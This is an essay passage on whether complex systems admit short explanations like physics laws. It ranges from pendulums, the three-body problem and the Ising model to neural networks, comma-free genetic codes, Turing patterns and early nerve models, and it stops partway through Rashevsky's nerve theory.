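# Whether complex systems have short explanations like those of physics

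## What a short explanation is, and how much of physics has one

Physics is known for explaining many phenomena with a few short laws. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and together with his laws of motion it accounts for the orbits of the planets, the tides and the path of a thrown stone. The equations of electromagnetism take four lines. This success has shaped what people expect of other subjects. Biologists have looked for similar laws in cells and brains, and some researchers now look for them in neural networks, the computer systems behind AI, which learn their abilities from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Whether they will find any depends partly on how these systems are built and partly on what "a short explanation" means, which people often disagree about.

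The most demanding kind of short explanation is a closed-form solution, an explicit formula built from finitely many standard operations and functions that gives the answer once numbers are put in. A short law is a weaker requirement, because a law describes only how a system changes, and the solution that gives the system's state at a particular time may be unmanageably long even when the law fits on one line. A short explanation can also be a short program that lets a computer produce the answer, however long it has to run. The length of the shortest program that prints a given object and then stops is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. Finally, a short explanation can be an approximate theory that leaves out the details and relates a few summary quantities, as the gas laws relate pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules.

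The last kind of explanation is one that a person can grasp, meaning they can hold it in mind and use it to judge, without calculating, what would happen if circumstances changed a little. Whether they can do this depends on the reader as well as on the explanation's length. A reader may grasp a page of plain prose in this way but not a one-line formula.

### The pendulum

A weight swinging on a string is enough to pull these five apart. Treat the weight as a single point and the string as weightless, write $\theta$ for the angle from the vertical, $\ell$ for the length of the string and $g$ for the acceleration of gravity. The law of motion is

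$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta .$$

For small swings, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$. With that replacement, the equation has an elementary solution: a weight released from rest at an angle $\theta_0$ follows $\theta(t)=\theta_0\cos(\sqrt{g/\ell}\;t)$, and one full swing takes $2\pi\sqrt{\ell/g}$, however wide the swing. *The Not-so-simple Pendulum* (Lynch, 2014) retells a story that Galileo noticed this in the cathedral at Pisa when he timed a chandelier against his pulse. Wider swings actually take longer, as he would have found with a better clock.

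How much longer is a question with an exact answer of a less familiar kind. As Reinberger, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *On the trajectory of the nonlinear pendulum*, set out, the period for a swing of any width short of the upright position is

$$T = 4\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{g}}\;K(k),\qquad K(k)=\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\phi}{\sqrt{1-k^2\sin^2\phi}},\qquad k=\sin\frac{\theta_0}{2}.$$

$K$ is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind. Mathematicians have worked with such integrals since the eighteenth century, and in the 1830s Joseph Liouville proved that one cannot in general reduce them to powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. For a swing of 10 degrees to either side, the correction to Galileo's constant period is about 0.2 per cent. At 90 degrees it is 18 per cent, at 170 degrees the swing takes more than twice as long, and the period grows without limit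 as the starting point approaches the upright. At the borderline energy, where the weight keeps climbing towards the top but never reaches it, Reinberger and colleagues give a solution in elementary functions. So the pendulum has a simple formula for very small swings and at the borderline energy, but not in between, although the same law applies throughout.

Sources differ on whether the wide swing has a closed-form solution because they differ on what "closed form" means. Reinberger and colleagues write that the integrals for the period have no closed-form evaluation, while *Nonlinear Pendulum* (2010) calls a solution in terms of elliptic functions and integrals closed form. Borwein and Crandall, in *Closed Forms*, call the term "commonplace, yet virtually devoid of rigor". MathWorld's *Closed-Form Solution* explains that anyone who dislikes an infinite sum in an answer can define the sum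 as a new function. Timothy Chow, in *What is a closed-form number?*, drew one principled boundary, admitting only what one can reach by arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. The benchmark for mathematical discovery in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) needed a rule that a machine could check. Its boundary is much wider, allowing any special function in a certain software library but no unevaluated integrals or infinite series. That library includes $K$, so the period has a closed form under the benchmark's rule but not under Chow's.

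The length of an explanation also depends on the language chosen. The single operation $E(x,y)=e^x-\log y$, together with the number 1, is enough to build every elementary function, and *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (2026) lists the translations. The exponential is $E(x,1)$, while the product of two numbers takes eight nested uses of $E$. That expression is long because the language has so few basic operations, not because multiplication is complicated.

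A program can avoid the trouble with $K$. It starts with the numbers 1 and $\cos(\theta_0/2)$, replaces them with their average and the square root of their product, and repeats this until the two agree. It then divides the small-swing period by the result to get the actual period. Carl Friedrich Gauss discovered that this procedure yields the elliptic integral. For a 90-degree swing, the numbers start at 1 and 0.7071, and after two rounds both are 0.8472, which gives a period 1.18 times the small-swing one. A more general program applies the law directly instead of using the formula for the period, moving the weight forward in tiny steps of time. That works for practically any short law but takes longer to run.

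The pendulum is already a theory of summary quantities. A brass weight of a hundred grams has about $10^{24}$ atoms, but the equation describes its position with a single angle and leaves out the atoms, the stretch of the string and the air. We can understand why wide swings take longer without using elliptic integrals. The pull back towards the bottom grows more slowly than the angle, so it is weaker in proportion to the width of a wide swing. A formula can sometimes help us understand too. Lynch models a pencil standing on its point as an upside-down pendulum ten centimetres long, and uses the fact that near the upright $K$ is close to a plain logarithm, $\log(8/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the initial tilt. Even if the tilt moves the top of the pencil by less than the radius of an atom, the pencil reaches the bottom of its swing in two and a half seconds. The logarithm shows why nobody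 balances pencils this way, since making the initial tilt ten times smaller adds less than a quarter of a second.

### Three bodies

For two bodies, Newton's law of gravitation has a famous short solution, in which each body follows an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. Finding where a planet will be on its ellipse at a given time is harder, because it requires solving Kepler's equation, which has no elementary solution. Adding a third body barely lengthens the law, since two forces now act on each body instead of one, but it makes the motion harder to solve for.

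The state of three bodies at any moment consists of 18 numbers, three for the position and three for the velocity of each. One traditional way to solve such a problem is to find quantities that stay constant as the bodies move, because each removes one unknown. *Exposition of Sundman's Regularization of the Three Body Problem* (Yeomans, 1966) derives the ten known quantities, leaving eight unknowns. One of the ten is for energy, three are for angular momentum, and six are for the steady motion of the centre of mass. In 1887 Ernst Heinrich Bruns, an astronomer in Leipzig, proved that no further algebraic ones exist, and Hristov (2025), in a seminar at Sofia University, draws the usual conclusion that the problem has no general closed-form solution. Henri Poincaré soon extended Bruns's result to a larger class of conserved quantities. He also discovered that three bodies can move in such a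 complicated way that a tiny change at the start leads to a very different course, which is now called chaos.

The three-body problem has an exact solution, although *Sur la solution de Sundman du probleme des trois corps* (2002) describes the contrary view as widely held. The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found one in 1909. The natural way to write a solution is as a power series in time, a sum of multiples of $t$, $t^2$, $t^3$ and so on, but such a series breaks down where bodies collide. Sundman replaced time with another variable, chosen so that the motion passes smoothly through a collision of two bodies, as though they bounced. This does not work when all three collide at once, but he proved that such a collision can happen only if the system's total angular momentum is zero, and he set that case aside. A last change of variable mapped all of time, past and future, to the interval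 between $-1$ and $1$, where the series for every coordinate converges. In the 1990s Qiu-Dong Wang extended the result to any number of bodies.

The French astronomer Belorizky later tested the series on a case with a known and very simple solution, in which three bodies sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle and circle their common centre, so that the coordinates are just $\cos t$ and $\sin t$. Yeomans reports that with three equal masses, Sundman's series needs more than $10^{80{,}000}$ terms to give one correct decimal place after roughly a sixth of a revolution. For comparison, the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. If two of the bodies each have only a two-hundredth of the total mass, the series needs more than $10^{8{,}000{,}000}$ terms.

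Sundman's solution is exact, explicit and valid for all time, but it is useless for predicting where the bodies will be. It did prove useful for studying what happens close to a collision, which is what Yeomans wanted it for. An infinite series is not a closed form by the definition above, so the usual verdict on the three-body problem still holds, but only on a technicality. Astronomers want a formula that gives the answer faster than following the bodies step by step, and Sundman's is vastly slower. Space agencies plot their trajectories with the short program, which applies Newton's law over and over in small steps.

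### Magnets and molecules

In magnetism the line between solved and unsolved falls in a curious place. The Ising model, named after the German physicist Ernst Ising, pictures a magnet as a grid of atoms, each of which points up ($s=+1$) or down ($s=-1$). Neighbours that agree lower the energy:

$$E=-J\sum_{\text{neighbours}} s_i s_j ,$$

where $J$ is the strength of the coupling. At temperature $T$ each arrangement occurs with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed conversion factor between temperature and energy. There is nothing more to the model than that. The labour is in the sum over arrangements, of which a grid of ten atoms by ten has some $10^{30}$.

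Ising did the sum for a single row of atoms in 1925 and found that the row loses its magnetism at every temperature above absolute zero. For an infinite square grid with no outside magnetic field, the chemist Lars Onsager did it in 1944. The grid is magnetic below a critical temperature given by $k_BT_c = 2J/\ln(1+\sqrt2)$, about $2.27J$, and not above it. A few years later he announced a formula for the strength of the magnetism below that point,

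$$M=\left[1-\sinh^{-4}\!\left(\frac{2J}{k_BT}\right)\right]^{1/8},$$

and C. N. Yang published the first proof in 1952. Onsager's expression for the energy contains $K$, the elliptic integral of the pendulum. The slow growth of $K$ that keeps a pendulum lingering near the top of its swing also makes the heat capacity of Onsager's grid infinite at the critical temperature.

In three dimensions, as in real magnets, the law is still the same one line, but each atom has six neighbours instead of the four it has on the square grid. Nobody has found an exact solution for this model, or for the square grid in an outside magnetic field. Physicists know the three-dimensional model's critical temperature, about $4.51J/k_B$, to about seven digits, but only from computer simulation. "No known solution" is a weaker claim here than what Bruns proved about three bodies, because someone might still find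 a formula, as Onsager did in 1944 for the square grid without a field.

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929, at the start of *Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems*, that physicists now had all the laws they needed for a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry. The only difficulty, he wrote, was that applying those laws exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". He asked for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complicated atoms without too much computation. Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, has an exact solution for hydrogen, which has one electron. No one has a closed-form solution for helium, which has two electrons and a nucleus, making three bodies. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) observe in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional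 brain* that for large molecules one can write the equation down but cannot use it directly, and they propose to define complexity as this gap between the laws and the phenomena.

Dirac's "only" may understate the difficulty. In *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017) discuss ammonia and arsine, two pyramid-shaped molecules with three hydrogen atoms at the base and a nitrogen or an arsenic atom at the tip. The quantum equations for the two isolated molecules differ in a single number, a mass, and both imply that the pyramid does not settle into pointing one way. Arsine does settle in the laboratory, which Chibbaro and Vulpiani attribute to its contact with an enormous number of other particles. If they are right, a chemist with unlimited computing power and the equation for the isolated molecule would still get arsine wrong, because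 part of the explanation lies in surroundings that no short law describes.

### What the laws leave out

So physics has closed-form solutions for a modest number of favoured cases and short laws for nearly everything. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, by the physicist Eugene Wigner (1960), is the best-known attempt to explain why the laws are so short and so accurate, and in what sense they are. The essay's description of what a law of nature contains is more useful here than its title and the word "miracle", which are what readers mostly remember.

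A law of mechanics is a conditional statement. If we know where bodies are, we can use it to calculate their accelerations, which are the second derivatives of their positions. We cannot work out from the law alone whether the bodies exist, where they are now or how fast they are moving. Wigner thinks it absurd to treat simple formulas for the second derivative as self-evident, given that there are no similar formulas for position and velocity. Newton's law does not explain why the earth that attracts Galileo's falling rocks exists, or why the moon's orbit is nearly circular. Physicists call such facts initial conditions, which Wigner defines as the aspects of the world in which we do not believe that accurate regularities exist. He leaves them to geologists and astronomers, who "have a hard time with them".

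Physics is therefore brief partly because physicists sorted the facts by whether they had a short description, and called only those that did laws. According to Chibbaro and Vulpiani, Wigner ranked the separation of laws from initial conditions as Newton's greatest contribution, above the law of gravitation itself. But sorting does not explain why the laws turned out far more accurate than anyone had reason to expect. Newton could check his law of gravitation to about 4 per cent, and by 1960 it had proved accurate to within a ten-thousandth of a per cent.

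How much is on the other side of the ledger? Chibbaro and Vulpiani argue that it is nearly everything one would need in order to reproduce the data. Their target is an old idea, which they trace to the physicist Ernst Mach and which Ray Solomonoff restated in the language of computer programs, that a scientific law is a device for compressing observations. They test it on about the simplest chaotic system there is. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, throw away the whole-number part, and repeat:

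$$x_{t+1}=2x_t \bmod 1 .$$

Written in binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right, so $0.1101\ldots$ becomes $0.101\ldots$ and then $0.01\ldots$. Each step drops the first digit after the point and brings forward later digits that were too far along to matter. To send a friend the whole sequence up to step $T$, you could send the rule and the starting number, but your friend needs about $T$ extra binary digits of the starting number to get step $T$ right to a given accuracy, so the message grows with the length of the sequence. It could be short only if the digits followed a pattern, and the logician Per Martin-Löf proved that for almost all numbers, no program much shorter than the digits will print them. Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that it is a confusion to call chaotic systems incompressible without saying whether one means the law, which is short here, or the output, which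 usually can't be compressed.

The mathematics is sound, but its implications for the physical world are less certain. "Almost all" refers to numbers picked evenly at random from an interval, and no theorem guarantees that the starting points of physical systems are distributed that way. The argument also matters much more in practice for some systems than for others. The doubling rule uses up one binary digit of the starting number at every step. The planets are also chaotic, but in 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that a small error in the positions of the inner planets takes about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Predicting their positions therefore takes about one and a half extra binary digits of starting data for every five million years. Newton was lucky to study the planets, because the same law would have been much harder to find from three stars of similar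 mass in close orbit around each other.

Fluids are at the other end. The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of water and air, also fit on one line. But by a standard estimate that Chibbaro and Vulpiani give, the number of numbers needed to describe a turbulent flow is the Reynolds number raised to the power 9/4. The Reynolds number measures how far the fluid's momentum outweighs its stickiness. When it is a million, describing the flow at a single instant takes some thirty trillion numbers, which nobody will ever measure. So no one can check the equations by following a turbulent flow in detail for long. Physicists trust them anyway, because they give the right averages, statistics and large-scale patterns, along with the right details for a short while. Weather forecasting works within the same limits. Physics succeeds here through a theory of summary quantities, not by solving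 the equations.

### Whether physicists choose the easy cases

A more deflating explanation for the short laws of physics is that physicists study what has them. Wigner raises this in his opening pages, where he reports a student's bewilderment at how narrow a selection of data physicists test their theories on, and he concedes much of it. Galileo found his regularity about falling bodies only because he used fairly heavy ones, which the air hardly affects. Wigner regards finding phenomena that depend on just a few controllable conditions as a large part of an experimenter's skill. He describes the machines whose behaviour physicists predict so well as situations physicists have built so that they know everything relevant. Richard Hamming, a mathematician and computer scientist who took up the question in 1980 under nearly the same title, put "we see what we look for" first among his partial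 explanations, and added that science answers comparatively few of the questions people have.

Teaching makes physics look even more solvable, because courses favor problems with simple solutions. *Simple and accurate complete elliptic integrals for the full range of modulus* (2025) notes that intermediate mechanics textbooks often omit the exact solution for a wide-swinging pendulum because the mathematics is difficult. A student who learns about the small swing, the two-body orbit and the hydrogen atom might well conclude that physical systems are generally solvable.

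Against closed-form solutions the objection seems to me-proof: the solvable cases are a tiny and carefully kept collection.

The objection that physicists select easy cases has much less force against short laws, because physicists also applied those laws beyond the cases where they found them. Wigner's best example is helium. Werner Heisenberg worked out his rules for quantum calculation from problems such as hydrogen, whose classical motion repeats itself regularly. Helium's classical motion does not, so the original rules had no meaning there. Physicists still applied the generalised theory to helium, which nobody had selected for being easy, and by 1960 the calculated energy of its lowest state agreed with measurement to one part in ten million. Newton's law of gravity for three bodies and the Navier–Stokes equations for turbulence also hold up well in cases where no one can solve them.

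Other replies to Wigner try to show that the usefulness of mathematics is not mysterious. Gorban and colleagues summarise a common one, which is that people developed mathematics as tools for solving practical problems, then as tools for improving those tools, and so on. Nobody should therefore be surprised that the later tools help with the earlier problems. That may explain why physicists have a suitable language, but not why the sentences they need are so short. Hamming concluded that all his explanations added together were not enough to account for how well mathematics works.

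The objection does still limit where we should expect short laws. We should expect them where most facts about a situation don't affect the outcome, and where an investigator can record the rest as initial conditions and leave them unexplained. A physicist who studies falling rocks loses little by doing this. But in a living cell, the initial conditions include which molecules are present and how they are arranged, and these are most of what a biologist needs to explain.

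### Neural networks: the basic terms

A neural network poses the same difficulty in an unusually clear form. It is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. The input, such as a picture or a piece of text turned into numbers, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the results, applies a fixed, simple function (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model has anywhere from billions to more than a trillion weights. No person chooses their values. They start out random, and a training program then runs the network on examples, measures its error with a formula called the objective, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The layout of the units (the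 architecture), the objective, the rule for adjusting the weights and the source of the examples together make up the training recipe. People write the recipe, and apart from the examples it can fit into a few pages of code, while the trained network's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Someone who asks for a short explanation of a neural network may mean an explanation of the recipe or of the trained network, and a short account of the recipe doesn't guarantee a short account of what the weights have come to do.

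## Elegant theories in biology that failed, and some that held

In the 1930s and 1940s, several physicists moved into biology, some expecting to find new laws there. Max Delbrück, a German theoretician, had heard Niels Bohr suggest in a 1932 lecture that atomic physics might fail to explain living things, much as Newton's mechanics had failed to explain atoms. Delbrück took up genetics, and then the viruses that infect bacteria, hoping that a simple enough organism would reveal a paradox that only a new law could resolve. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger based part of *What Is Life?* (1944) on Delbrück's early work. He argued that a gene must be a large molecule whose atoms, arranged in no repeating pattern, spell out a "code-script" for the organism. He also thought that living matter obeyed the known laws of physics but probably followed other, undiscovered laws as well. Trubetskov (2015),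 in *Mathematical modelling of biological systems*, remarks that the book is widely known but little read.

Schrödinger was right about the molecule. James Watson and Francis Crick, a physicist by training, needed only ordinary chemistry to work out the structure of DNA in 1953, and Delbrück never found the paradox he was looking for.

Nicolas Rashevsky wanted to apply the methods of physics to biology rather than discover new laws. He was a Ukrainian-born theoretical physicist who studied droplets for Westinghouse in Pittsburgh, and he knew that a droplet can split in two when it grows past a certain size. Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*, repeats his story of asking a biologist at a social occasion whether cells divide in the same way. The biologist told him that nobody knew and nobody could know, because this was biology.

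Rashevsky's answer was to treat the cell as a sphere of radius $r$ in a liquid that contains food at concentration $n_0$. If the concentration inside is $n$, food enters through the surface at a rate $4\pi r^2h(n_0-n)$, and the cell uses it up throughout its volume at a rate $\tfrac43\pi r^3qn$, where $h$ and $q$ are constants. In a steady state the two rates are equal, which gives

$$n=\frac{n_0}{1+qr/3h}.$$

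The concentration inside therefore falls as the cell grows. Rashevsky used rates like these, together with surface tension, to derive a critical size at which the cell should divide. When he presented this work to biologists at Cold Spring Harbor in 1934, they objected that not all cells are spheres. He replied that one has to start with the simplest case, as Galileo had done with falling bodies.

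It did not persuade them. A speaker named E. B. Wilson responded with a set of axioms. Lamm's *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* quotes the first, "science need not be mathematical". The second was that a mathematical subject need not be scientific. The historian Evelyn Fox Keller identifies this Wilson as the cell biologist of that name, but he was more probably Edwin Bidwell Wilson, a mathematician and statistician at Harvard. If so, one of the sharpest critics at the meeting was well able to follow the equations.

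Keller, who had trained as a theoretical physicist, used Rashevsky as a main example of a wider misunderstanding. In *Making Sense of Life* (2002), she argues that scientific communities have different standards for explanation. A mathematical physicist may be satisfied to learn that an imaginary system could behave as an embryo does, while an experimental biologist wants to know whether the embryo really does it that way. In *Biology's Clash of Civilizations*, published by Project Syndicate, she recalls meeting this difference in her own classroom. She gave her students a biological problem with 11 variables and showed, reasoning only from units of measurement, that they needed to study just three. The students complained that she couldn't know this without doing the experiments.

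That can't be the whole explanation, because biologists of the same period accepted other mathematics. Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out how natural selection changes the frequency of genes in a population, starting from cases as idealised as Rashevsky's. Abraham attributes the difference to prediction. The geneticists derived consequences that others could check in natural populations, while Rashevsky wrote in 1936 that the interest of his science lay also in "its internal logical consistency and beauty". That year a Danish biochemist, Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, reviewed his papers for the foundation that funded them. He noticed that when the argument could go several ways, Rashevsky chose the mathematically simplest more and more often as the calculation went on. By 1954 Rashevsky had lost his grants.

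### A code without commas

Crick was a much better biologist than Rashevsky, but he too was once persuaded by an elegant argument that proved wrong. DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, called bases, and a protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. Watson and Crick compiled the list of twenty themselves, from what the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* describes as dispersed and confused information. The order of the bases determines the order of the amino acids. There are only 16 possible pairs of bases, which is too few to specify twenty amino acids, and there are 64 possible triplets, which seems too many.

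In *Comma-less Codes* (1956), Crick, Griffith and Orgel promised to derive "the magic number, twenty". They circulated the note in the RNA Tie Club, an informal group of scientists interested in the problem, and published a version as *Codes Without Commas* (1957).

Crick and his co-authors began with the problem of how a cell finds the start of each triplet, since a chain of bases has no spaces. English has the same problem if three-letter words are written without gaps. Someone who reads THECATATETHERAT in threes but starts one letter late will find the word HER, which isn't in the sentence. Crick and his co-authors supposed that only some triplets have a meaning, and that these are chosen so that a wrong starting point always produces nonsense. They then asked how many triplets can have a meaning under that rule.

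A triplet of three identical bases cannot. If AAA stood for an amino acid, two of that amino acid in a row would be AAAAAA, and one could read AAA from the first letter, the second or the third. That removes 4 of the 64. The other 60 fall into groups of three that are rotations of one another, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. If ABC has a meaning, then ABCABC can occur, and it contains both BCA and CAB at the wrong starting points, so they must be nonsense. At most one triplet in each group can have a meaning, and the number of groups is

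$$\frac{64-4}{3}=20 .$$

This shows only that there can't be more than twenty, so the note gives an example to show that twenty is possible. It puts the four letters in the order A, B, C, D and gives a meaning to the twenty triplets whose middle letter comes later than the first and no earlier than the third. When two of these triplets, $xyz$ and $x'y'z'$, are side by side, neither overlapping triplet has a meaning. The triplet $yzx'$ would need $z$ to come later than $y$, which the rule forbids for $xyz$. The triplet $zx'y'$ would need $x'$ to come no earlier than $y'$, which the rule forbids for $x'y'z'$. The limit can't always be reached. With a four-letter alphabet and two-letter words, the same counting gives six, but the maximum is five.

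With one plausible assumption about how cells read the code, a few lines of algebra produced twenty, the number everyone wanted to explain. Crick and colleagues were more careful than the argument's later reputation suggests. They wrote only that it might conceivably matter to biology, and that "in any case it makes a nice problem". They opened the paper with Francis Bacon's warning that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument". The argument also left most of the code unexplained, because several different sets of twenty triplets satisfy the rule, and the rule does not determine which triplet codes for which amino acid.

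Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the National Institutes of Health, had meanwhile begun to study the problem with biochemical experiments, in 1959 according to Caskey and Leder's *The RNA code*. They broke open bacteria and collected the contents, which could still make protein for a while if supplied with RNA, the copy of a gene from which cells build proteins. In 1961 they supplied an artificial RNA whose only base was uracil (U). On the comma-free theory UUU is nonsense, so the mixture should have made no protein, but it made long chains of one amino acid, phenylalanine.

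This ruled out every comma-free code, whatever its word length, because a word made of one repeated letter is always ambiguous next to a copy of itself. Nirenberg announced the result to a small audience at a congress in Moscow that summer. He then repeated the talk for the entire congress, and Caskey and Leder record that Crick was among those who urged him to.

Later that year Crick, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues found out how cells do keep their place. They used mutations that add or remove a base in a virus gene. One or two changes of the same kind ruined the gene, but three together often restored it, because the cell reads the bases in threes from a fixed starting point. The 1956 note had mentioned this possibility, with the cell starting at one end and filling each position in turn, but set it aside because there was no evidence either way.

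In the real code, 61 of the 64 triplets specify amino acids and the other three are stop signals. Leucine, serine and arginine have six triplets each, while methionine and tryptophan have one. This code is less tidy than the comma-free code, but a one-letter error is much less likely to make a triplet meaningless. In the example from the 1956 note, 80 of the 180 possible one-letter changes to meaningful triplets (44 per cent) produce nonsense. In the real code, 4 per cent of such changes produce a stop signal, and about a quarter leave the amino acid unchanged. Crick (1968) later proposed that the code at first covered only a few amino acids, that others took over some of the triplets when this brought an advantage, and that the code eventually stopped changing. If so, twenty is the number it had reached by then, and people could have derived it from a counting argument only by luck.

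### Seven stripes

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, published a theory in 1952 of how an embryo that starts out uniform could develop a pattern. It needs only two chemicals that react with each other and spread by diffusion. In the version biologists now usually give, one of them, the activator, speeds up the production of both itself and the other, the inhibitor, which slows the activator down. Let $u$ and $v$ be small departures of the two from their uniform levels along a line of tissue. Then

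$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=au+bv+D_u\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial x^2},\qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial t}=cu+dv+D_v\frac{\partial^2v}{\partial x^2},$$

where $a$ and $c$ are positive, $b$ and $d$ are negative, and $D_u$ and $D_v$ measure how fast each chemical spreads. Without diffusion, any disturbance dies away if $a+d<0$ and $ad-bc>0$. One would expect diffusion to smooth things out still further. Turing's discovery was that it can do the reverse, and in this system it does so whenever

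$$D_v\,a+D_u\,d>2\sqrt{D_uD_v(ad-bc)} .$$

Given the other conditions, this can hold only if the inhibitor spreads faster than the activator. A chance local excess of activator then grows, because the activator promotes itself. The activator also produces inhibitor, which spreads into the surrounding tissue and prevents other peaks from forming nearby. Another peak can grow beyond the inhibitor's reach. The pattern that first appears has a spacing of $2\pi\,[D_uD_v/(ad-bc)]^{1/4}$. This formula doesn't include the tissue's length, so longer tissue should have more stripes rather than wider ones.

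Biologists were slow to take up Turing's model. Turing called it "a simplification and an idealization", and its reactions were imaginary. *Patterning, From Conifers to Consciousness* (Lacalli, 2022) recounts that the embryologist C. H. Waddington thought a process so dependent on chance could explain dapples and mottles at most. In the 1980s geneticists found stripes in the fruit fly that seemed to fit the theory very well. Before the embryo, which is about half a millimetre long, has any visible segments, the protein of a gene called *even-skipped* forms seven bands around it. The bands are very regular, about 40 micrometres apart, and appear almost simultaneously. Lacalli, a theorist, admits that he was among those who took them as strong circumstantial evidence for a mechanism like Turing's.

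A Turing mechanism makes all its stripes by one process, so no part of it is responsible for any particular stripe. In the fly, however, five separate stretches of DNA near the *even-skipped* gene, called enhancers, turn the gene on in its seven stripes. When experimenters joined one of these enhancers to a marker gene, the marker became active in only one stripe or, in some cases, two.

Two proteins that are plentiful in the front part of the embryo, Bicoid and Hunchback, attach to the stretch of DNA that controls the second stripe and turn the gene on. Two others, Giant and Krüppel, turn it off. Giant is present just in front of where the stripe will form and Krüppel just behind, so the gene is active only in the narrow gap between them. The other stripes depend on other combinations. Akam (1989) summed up the finding in the title *Making stripes inelegantly*.

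Lacalli suggests that the fruit fly evolved its roundabout mechanism because it is faster. Beetles and other insects that develop in an older way form their segments one after another, with the help of a molecular clock, which takes longer. Fruit fly larvae compete with fungi and worms for rotting food, so hours matter. He adds that in Turing's mechanism, feedback between the chemicals corrects errors from random noise while the pattern is forming, whereas in the fly, natural selection has already done much of the correcting by eliminating flies whose stripes came out badly. The result of that selection is in the detailed sequence of the enhancers, which no short equation for the chemistry would reveal.

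An accurate model of how the fly forms its segments can therefore be as hard to understand as the fly itself. Reviewing Keller's book in The New York Review of Books, the geneticist Richard Lewontin describes a model of five other genes that help to form the segments. It had 136 equations and about 50 constants that nobody had measured, and he reports that no biologically reasonable set of values produced the right pattern. He leaves out that George von Dassow and his colleagues, who published the model in 2000, then added two more interactions between the genes. After that, about one in 200 randomly chosen sets of values worked, far more than they had expected. But Keller also complained that even a successful model of this sort is "cumbersome, messy" and opaque to intuition, and the extra interactions did not fix that.

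### Fish, fingers and fins

Keller called Turing's model greatly disappointing, and the evidence from the fly gave her reason to. The model has done better in vertebrates. In 1995 Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai watched the stripes of growing angelfish. When the stripes had moved about twice as far apart, new ones appeared in the gaps and restored the original spacing. A fixed pattern would only have stretched as the fish grew. New stripes are what we would expect if a process that sets their spacing were still running in the skin.

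An experiment on mouse embryos tested the chemistry more directly. The roof of a mouse's mouth has regular ridges, and Jeremy Green and his team at King's College London identified two proteins that act as activator and inhibitor there. When they cut out a developing ridge, the replacement branched off a neighbouring ridge, as expected from a Turing mechanism, instead of starting at the cut edge. Discover's *Tiger Stripes Explained* reported this as proof of how animals get their stripes and blotches. The researchers believed that fur patterns form in the same way, but they had tested only the ridges in the mouth.

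The most thoroughly studied case is the hand. Mouse digits begin as rods of future cartilage, which are visible early because their cells make a protein called Sox9 and the cells between them do not. In 2012 Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues removed more and more copies of Hox genes from mice that already had extra digits. The mice grew even more digits, up to 14 on one paw, and the digits were thinner and closer together. If the genes set the identity of each digit separately, as the fly's enhancers do for its stripes, removing them should have reduced the number of digits. The genes seemed instead to adjust the spacing of a repeating pattern.

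Jelena Raspopovic and colleagues then looked for the chemicals, and in 2014 they proposed a circuit made up of Sox9 and two families of signalling proteins, Bmp and Wnt. They mapped where each was active, then simulated the circuit on a computer model of a growing limb. When they blocked Bmp in cultured limb buds, Sox9 faded and the digits failed to form. When they blocked Wnt, Sox9 spread into the gaps between digits. Both results agreed with the simulation. But the circuit alone did not produce digits that fan out properly. For that, the simulation also needed other signals, which vary smoothly across the limb, to adjust the circuit from place to place.

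Later work has mostly supported them. In 2016 Koh Onimaru and colleagues reported evidence of the same circuit in the fins of the catshark, where it produces a more spot-like arrangement of cartilage. This suggests that the mechanism is older than fingers. In 2023 James Glover and colleagues found that human fingerprints also form by a Turing-type process that involves Wnt. The ridges spread in waves from a few starting points until the waves meet.

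The mechanisms behind these successes differ somewhat from Turing's original theory. Sox9 stays inside the cell that makes it, so the circuit in the hand is not a pair of diffusing chemicals. Lacalli notes that in fish the interactions are between pigment cells. He and other theorists now count any chemical, cellular or mechanical process as Turing-type if it reinforces itself locally and has some effect at a distance. So a general idea about how patterns can arise has held up, and it is harder to refute than Turing's two equations were. In the hand, at least, experimenters have proposed specific roles for the molecules and tested those roles.

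### The nerve impulse

A second success concerns a problem that Rashevsky had also worked on. A nerve fibre carries signals as brief electrical pulses, and it fires only if the stimulus is strong enough and lasts long enough. In 1933 Rashevsky proposed that a current $I$ changes the concentrations of two substances, one that excites the nerve, $e$, and one that inhibits it, $i$:

$$\frac{de}{dt}=KI-k(e-e_0),\qquad \frac{di}{dt}=MI-m(i-i_0).$$

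Here $e_0$ and $i_0$ are the concentrations at rest, the other letters are constants, and the nerve fires when $e$ exceeds $i$. He did not say at first what the substances were. He presented his theory of nerve conduction to physiologists in 1936, and Harry Grundfest pointed out that the value of one constant depended on the kind of stimulus and on the experimental set-up, according to Abraham.

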